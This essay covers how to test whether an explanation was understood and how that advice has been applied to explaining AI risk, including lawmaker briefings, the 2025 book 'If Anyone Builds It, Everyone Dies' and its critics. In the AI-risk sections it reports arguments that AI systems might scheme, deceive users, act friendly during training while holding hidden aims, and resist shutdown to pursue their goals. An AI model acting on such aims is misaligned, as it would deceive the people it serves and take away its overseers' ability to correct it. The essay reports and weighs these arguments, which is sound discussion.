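Bayes's theorem can show how much better a new problem tests understanding than a paraphrase does. Suppose 50 out of 100 listeners have understood an explanation. If 45 of them can paraphrase it well, but so can 40 of the others, a listener who paraphrases it well has a 53 per cent chance of having understood (45 out of 85), barely more than the initial 50 per cent. If 40 of those who understood can solve a new problem, but only 5 of the others can, a listener who solves it has an 89 per cent chance (40 out of 45). The numbers are illustrative, but any test that both groups pass at nearly the same rate is of little use.

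The problem needs to be one where the likely mistakes lead to different answers, so that the writer can tell from a wrong answer which part to rewrite. Suppose that one fruit in ten is a banana, 90 per cent of bananas are yellow, and so are 30 per cent of the other fruits. How likely is a yellow fruit to be a banana? The right answer is 25 per cent, because out of 100 fruits there are 9 yellow bananas and 27 other yellow fruits. Yudkowsky's listener would presumably have said 90 per cent. Someone who says 10 per cent has ignored the colour, and someone who says 60 per cent has subtracted 30 from 90.

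The question used to check understanding should also look unlike the worked example, or readers may just copy the procedure. Yudkowsky's essay describes second-graders who hear that eighteen people get on a bus, followed by seven more. When someone asks how old the driver is, many answer twenty-five.

The timing of a check also matters. A commenter on *Double Illusion of Transparency* had taught gifted thirteen-year-olds Cantor's proof that some infinities are larger than others. They seemed to follow every step until the conclusion, when they cried, "But infinity is infinity!" Asking a question after each step might have exposed the confusion earlier.

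A later test can reveal a difference that an immediate one misses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students’ estimation*, randomly assigned 231 South Korean medical students to watch a fifteen-minute video about either the conditional probability formula or a tree of counts. Among students who had never had a class on the subject, both groups averaged 87 per cent immediately afterwards. A month later, the counts group averaged 75 per cent and the formula group 59. About a quarter of all the participants skipped the later test, so the exact gap is uncertain.

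### When lower is worse

Among all the students in that trial, counts had no reliable advantage over the formula. The formula seemed to work better for students who had already had a class on the subject and got every question right before the video. A month later, those who had watched the formula video averaged 85 per cent, and those who had watched the counts video averaged 77 per cent. Kim and colleagues chose this comparison after the fact, from among several, so the difference may be a fluke.

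It does fit a wider pattern that psychologists call the expertise reversal effect, in which help that benefits beginners holds back people who know more. The usual explanation is that experienced learners already have a way of organising the material and must spend effort reconciling it with guidance they don't need. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. An explainer who aims several grades too low can therefore hinder experienced readers as well as bore them.

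Simple writing carries a risk for beginners too. The psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues have found an "easiness effect": lay readers agree more with a scientific claim, and feel less need of an expert, after reading an easy, popular account of it than after reading a harder one. Keeping the technical terms doesn't remove this risk, because jargon can also produce false satisfaction. Francisco Cruz and Tania Lombrozo found that jargon could make explanations more satisfying to lay readers even as it made them harder to understand, because readers assumed that the unfamiliar words filled the gaps.

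One commenter under Yudkowsky's post loved *QED*, Richard Feynman's popular book on quantum physics, at age nine, but later decided that it "hadn't taught me a single bit of physics". Another commenter objected that it had probably made later physics easier to learn. The first commenter's enjoyment and later disappointment can't show whether the book helped, but having them try a physics problem might have.

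A writer can stop simplifying when at least eight out of ten new readers at the intended level solve a new problem. If only half of such readers could solve it, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time. The readers have to be new because anyone who struggled through an earlier draft has already learned something from it.

A second version is worth writing when removing a passage makes newcomers fail but helps experienced readers. Yudkowsky received about as many complaints that his essay was too long as that it was too short, so raising or lowering the level of the whole essay would have pleased one group but made the essay worse for the other. Before writing two versions, it helps to give the readers who complain a problem to solve. Those who find the essay too long but can solve the problem need a shorter version. If they can't solve it, they probably need a better explanation, and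 cutting steps would make things worse.

Yudkowsky eventually chose to offer several versions of an explanation for different readers. In *Eliezer's vision for Arbital*, he wrote that an explanation for a high-school student who is good at maths would be "painfully long and boring for a mathematician". His old essay, *Bayes’ Theorem*, now opens with a request to read the Arbital guide instead. In Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, readers choose how much they want to learn and say whether they can read algebra easily, then get either a single fast page or a path of three, eight or twelve pages.

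Sorting readers by what they know doesn't always give them the version they want. In *Examples first* (2017), a blogger who had taken maths courses at university preferred the beginner's version to the one the questionnaire had picked. The blogger would rather do problems about socks in a drawer than read about abstract variables A and B. Arbital's guide had two buttons, "Say what?" and "Go faster", that let readers change level partway through.

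## How the advice has been used in explaining AI risk

Writers on LessWrong and related forums link to Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, a post about missing steps, far more often than to *Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!*. GreaterWrong lists about 240 posts and comments that link to the first and 57 that link to the second. The highest-scoring page that links to the first is a 2025 account of briefing British lawmakers about AI. Nearly all the links to the second from discussions of AI risk are in comments, including one under "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. Other people may have absorbed the advice without linking to it, but there is no way to trace this.

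LessWrong members use both posts to advise each other on writing. According to LessWrong's *Inferential Distance*, many of them consider it a classic error to expect short inferential distances. "Aim Low" is near the top of *Good Explanations (Advice)*, a collection of LessWrong posts. Muehlhauser (2011) linked to both posts in *Rhetoric for the Good*. He had been writing quickly to fill inferential gaps, but had decided to work harder on his prose because "people read only what is exciting". He thought that reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) needed its own Richard Dawkins. Neither of the 2007 posts discusses how to hold readers' interest, though even a complete explanation doesn't help readers who stop partway through.

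*No, You Need to Write Clearer* (NicholasKross, 2023) is addressed to people who work on AI safety and links only to "Expecting Short Inferential Distances". It opens with a complaint that Yudkowsky was doing something obviously bad, and NicholasKross had to guess what that was. The post advises writers to include steps that seem safe to skip, explain each concept in several ways, link to pages that set out their assumptions, and spell out that A implies B. Most of this advice is about missing steps, so a writer could follow it and still be writing for specialists. "Call for Distillers", a 2022 LessWrong post that asked for clearer write-ups of alignment research, is on neither list of links.

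### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has tried the advice on an audience that knew very little about AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the group's meetings with members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. They had mostly used it for simple tasks, such as getting help with a speech, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

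Few had anyone who could brief them. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. An American advocate quoted in her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, described a similar level of knowledge in Washington. One member of Congress didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model works, and the director of a district office asked for help explaining what a data centre is.

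García Martínez quotes a passage from "Expecting Short Inferential Distances" about explainers who don't go back enough steps, which ends with Yudkowsky's warning that "you're just talking to yourself". She doesn't cite "Aim Low", but her rules cover how simply to explain as well as how far back to start. She says speakers should assume no prior knowledge and replace terms such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" with plain descriptions of what they refer to.

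She also advises against mentioning that AI systems can scheme, or pursue hidden aims of their own, before explaining how such behaviour could arise. Her slogan for that groundwork is "AI is grown, not built", and the explanation behind it has roughly four steps:

1. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and broadly understand how it works.
2. AI developers instead feed large amounts of data to a neural network, which learns from the patterns in it.
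3. Looking inside the finished network tells them little about how it works.
4. The network may therefore behave in ways that nobody programmed, including deceiving its users.

She reports that the last step greatly surprised lawmakers. Someone who hears only that AI can scheme may imagine that a programmer wrote the scheming in, or that the machine is conscious or evil.

Some listeners held beliefs that kept them from accepting the argument. One parliamentarian said that if a company were developing a dangerous system, its board would stop it. García Martínez recommends asking questions until a belief like this comes out, then challenging it gently, for instance by asking whether boards always prevent harm. This parliamentarian's doubt was about companies, so more facts about neural networks wouldn't have helped.

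She tests new arguments on staffers, who ask more questions than their bosses and are more candid about what they don't understand. She keeps about 80 per cent of the pitch fixed and experiments with the rest. The pitch also has to be simple enough for lawmakers to repeat, since constituents and colleagues will ask why they support the campaign.

García Martínez gives little weight to praise from parliamentarians, who are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. She looks instead at whether they offer introductions, volunteer to sponsor an event or support the campaign in public. This is a sensible guard against the double illusion of transparency. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had publicly endorsed a statement that cites the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

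When ControlAI first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The campaign kept the word, and by February 2026 it had held 140 introductory briefings and had more than 100 supporters. The staffers and MPs had understood the statement but predicted that their colleagues wouldn't sign it. An explainer has less reason to defer to such a prediction than to a listener who says "I don't follow".

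### Signatures and understanding

García Martínez calls a politician's public stance "a tangible, verifiable signal that they understand the issue". It is certainly better evidence of understanding than a compliment, because a politician who signs takes a risk. But a signature mostly shows agreement. One lawmaker might sign only because people they respect already had, and another might follow the whole argument but decline because they think regulation would do more harm than good.

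García Martínez says that when an advocate announces that AI poses an extinction risk, the listener asks "How so?", and the advocate lacks the authority to answer convincingly. She therefore opens her pitch to lawmakers with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She hands over the list of signatories, which includes the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers scan the names, and some remark that even Bill Gates is there. She then explains why these people are worried.

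Citing the people who build AI replaces inferential steps with authority. A lawmaker needs a long chain of reasoning to get from "AI is grown" to "AI could kill everyone", but only one step to get from "the people building it say so" to "I should take this seriously". That step is reasonable for someone who can't check the chain. To those who suspect company bosses of hyping their products, García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. But if the names persuade people, the rate of signing is weak evidence of whether the explanation worked. The easiness effect may also lead people to agree with a simple pitch without understanding it.

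Nor did anyone test how many similar lawmakers would sign after a pitch full of jargon, or after one without the signatories. lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found that it had recruited parliamentarians unusually quickly. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win 246, whereas ControlAI had 125 after sixteen months. Both authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they disclose the conflict of interest. The campaigns they compared had different causes and resources, and they didn't test different ways of explaining the same thing.

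ControlAI's totals from 5 May 2026 suggest that much of the recruitment happened without an explanation in person. It had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who hadn't already backed the campaign signed after one. If 160 meetings had each been with a different politician, that rate would give about 78 signatures. The campaign had 125 supporters, so unless many meetings included several politicians, dozens must have signed before a meeting or without one.

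The success rate also rose, from one in three to nearly one in two. The pitch may have improved, but García Martínez describes other changes that would also have raised the rate. After the first 40 or 50 supporters, lawmakers began introducing their colleagues, and more constituents wrote to their MPs. Sexualised deepfakes had also made the harms of AI harder to ignore.

Some supporters have since raised superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles. Their comments there are better evidence of understanding than their signatures, particularly if they can answer an objection that wasn't in the briefing. ControlAI could learn more by randomly choosing which lawmakers see the list of names before hearing the explanation and which see it afterward. It could then ask both groups why a company can't simply delete a behaviour it dislikes from an AI system.

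### The 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in September 2025, gave him a chance to follow his own advice before a mass audience. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. They argue that because developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, the systems end up with preferences that nobody chose. A superintelligent system, they say, would pursue those preferences with every resource it could get, and humanity would die as a side effect, leaving nobody to learn from the failure.

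In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares describes the book as concise, at about 60,000 words, and meant for a broad audience. His announcement includes advance praise for its clarity. The actor Stephen Fry thought it explained the subject to general readers better than any of the scores of books he had read. The blogger Tim Urban praised its "crystal-clear explainers", and Yishan Wong, a former head of Reddit, called it the best simple explanation of AI risk he had read.

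Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary reader understood. Soares also quotes a MIRI colleague, Rob Bensinger, who had spent years trying to make the same arguments and declared that the authors had "SOLVED THE PROBLEM". Bensinger may be right, but someone who has argued a case for years is badly placed to notice what a newcomer would miss. A commenter who had helped with the book was more specific, reporting that an early draft had let them trace "a continuous, solid line" from the way developers train AI to the strange drives it might acquire. That is close to Yudkowsky's standard for a clear argument, although this reader had also followed the subject for a long time.

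Critics disagreed about how well the book explains its case. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing and "marginally less condescending", but "significantly less coherent". Her main example is fast takeoff, the idea that AI will go abruptly from below human ability to far above it. If progress is gradual, developers might learn from weaker systems and have more than one chance to get things right. Collier therefore thinks the argument needs fast takeoff, yet the idea gets only two sentences in the introduction. If she is right, the book was simplified by leaving out a necessary step. Yudkowsky has replied that his case doesn't depend on fast takeoff. Collier recommends that newcomers read his old blog posts instead, because they at least contain the full argument.

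Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book a chore to read and its prose "unbearably smug". Yudkowsky had warned in 2007 that explainers who hint at special knowledge seem condescending. The reviewer complains that the authors don't adequately explain chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) or distillation (in which one model learns from another's output). But they spend five pages on nuclear reactors and the Chernobyl disaster. Like the students in Tullis and Feder's trivia experiment, the authors may have lost track of what others find hard. The reviewer acknowledges that others called the book "extremely readable" and considers it better than Yudkowsky's blog posts.

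dvd, a reader with a background in social science and national security, reviewed the book on LessWrong in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*. They found it pleasant to read but often couldn't tell how literally to take its analogies. In one analogy, evolution gave people a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, and they went on to invent sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. The book uses this to show that training can produce preferences its designer never intended. But to dvd this easy example suggested the opposite, because evolution "wanted" people to reproduce, and in a world of cheap sugar a sweetener without calories may bring them closer to that goal.

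This reader also couldn't find any argument for why an AI would want to survive. Commenters gave one in a couple of sentences, arguing that a system can't achieve its goal, whatever that is, after someone has shut it down. One of Transformer's commenters defended the book's gaps by pointing to its online resources, which go into much more detail. But dvd had also looked at the online supplement and was still unconvinced in several places. The book moved dvd towards worrying about extinction but didn't persuade them that it was likely.

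In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, a lay reader in Spain said the book had cleared up several misunderstandings. The reader summarised the argument at length, saw how it followed from its premises, and defended the parables as suited to the intended audience. But they doubted the premises and put the risk at about one in five, far below the figure of over 90 per cent they attributed to the authors. The reader's summary is better evidence that the book can get its argument across than any of the advance praise.

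Neither reader was a complete newcomer, since both already knew of LessWrong. People who have never heard of the site are unlikely to post reviews there. The book may have reached people who knew much less about AI, but we can't tell from these reviews whether they understood it.

### Critics who understand and disagree

Anyone who believes in large inferential distances can easily answer critics by saying they must have missed a step. The concept encourages this reply because distance depends on what a listener accepts, so someone who has never heard of a premise and someone who has studied it and thinks it false both count as distant. The person who thinks it false needs a counterargument rather than more explanation, but an explainer who treats both as lacking background never has to provide that counterargument.

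Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, is hard to dismiss in this way. Pope works on AI alignment and puts the chance of doom at about 5 per cent. He cites Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with surprising beliefs develop a private language, and that outsiders seldom learn it and so object only in general terms. Pope therefore goes through a podcast interview with Yudkowsky claim by claim.

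One of those claims is that training an AI for one thing may produce a desire for another. Evolution shaped people to want foods like honey and gazelle meat, but they ended up wanting ice cream. Pope objects that evolution acts on genes, which only set up the brain's learning process. A modern person learns to like ice cream because eating it is rewarding. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore like two systems with different training, not one system that behaved well in training and then went wrong. AI developers, by contrast, adjust what the system itself learns. Pope concludes that they should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, though he grants that this isn't easy.

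Pope may be wrong, but he has followed the argument to a particular step and given a reason for rejecting that step. In the interview, Yudkowsky said that optimists "have not run into the actual problems of alignment". Pope found this "pretty patronizing", because it implied that he was optimistic only through inexperience.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also reject the comparison with evolution. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They object to the 2025 book's explanations as well as its conclusion, and say that Yudkowsky and Soares use parables in place of clearly stated premises, which makes it hard to know what to reply to. The chapter with the main argument has about 800 words of fictional dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an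 imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real systems.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can't be falsified. If an AI behaves badly, Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a sign of alien drives, and if it behaves well, they say it learned to act friendly in training. By that reasoning, the critics write, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. A similar complaint applies to an explainer who takes agreement as a sign that the listener understood and blames all disagreement on inferential distance, since no response could then count against the argument.

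A commenter under the essay replied that some arguments about future AI have to be logical instead of empirical, because the dangerous behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable, or might be easy to correct until then. The commenter added that when researchers do produce it in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. This is a fair answer to anyone who insists on seeing a hostile superintelligence before worrying about one, but it only partly answers Barnett and colleagues, who explicitly don't ask for that. They want the theory to make falsifiable predictions about earlier, weaker systems.

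People who know the case well also disagree about its premises, and plain wording can make a disputed premise look like a single easy step. In the discussion under dvd's review, one commenter argued that whatever happens with weaker systems, people will eventually face an "overwhelming superintelligence" and get no second chance. Another objected that this short phrase contains many assumptions about how suddenly such a system would appear and how different it would be from the one before.

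*Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, a 2023 list of norms for debate, recommends trying to state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters would. This is harder than the paraphrasing that misled Yudkowsky in 2002, and it helps distinguish a gap in understanding from a disagreement. If a critic can do it and still objects, more background is unlikely to help. An explainer who suspects a gap should also be able to say which step is missing, as the commenters could when dvd asked why an AI would want to survive. Pope has already said that he rejects the comparison with evolution, so Yudkowsky would have to defend it.
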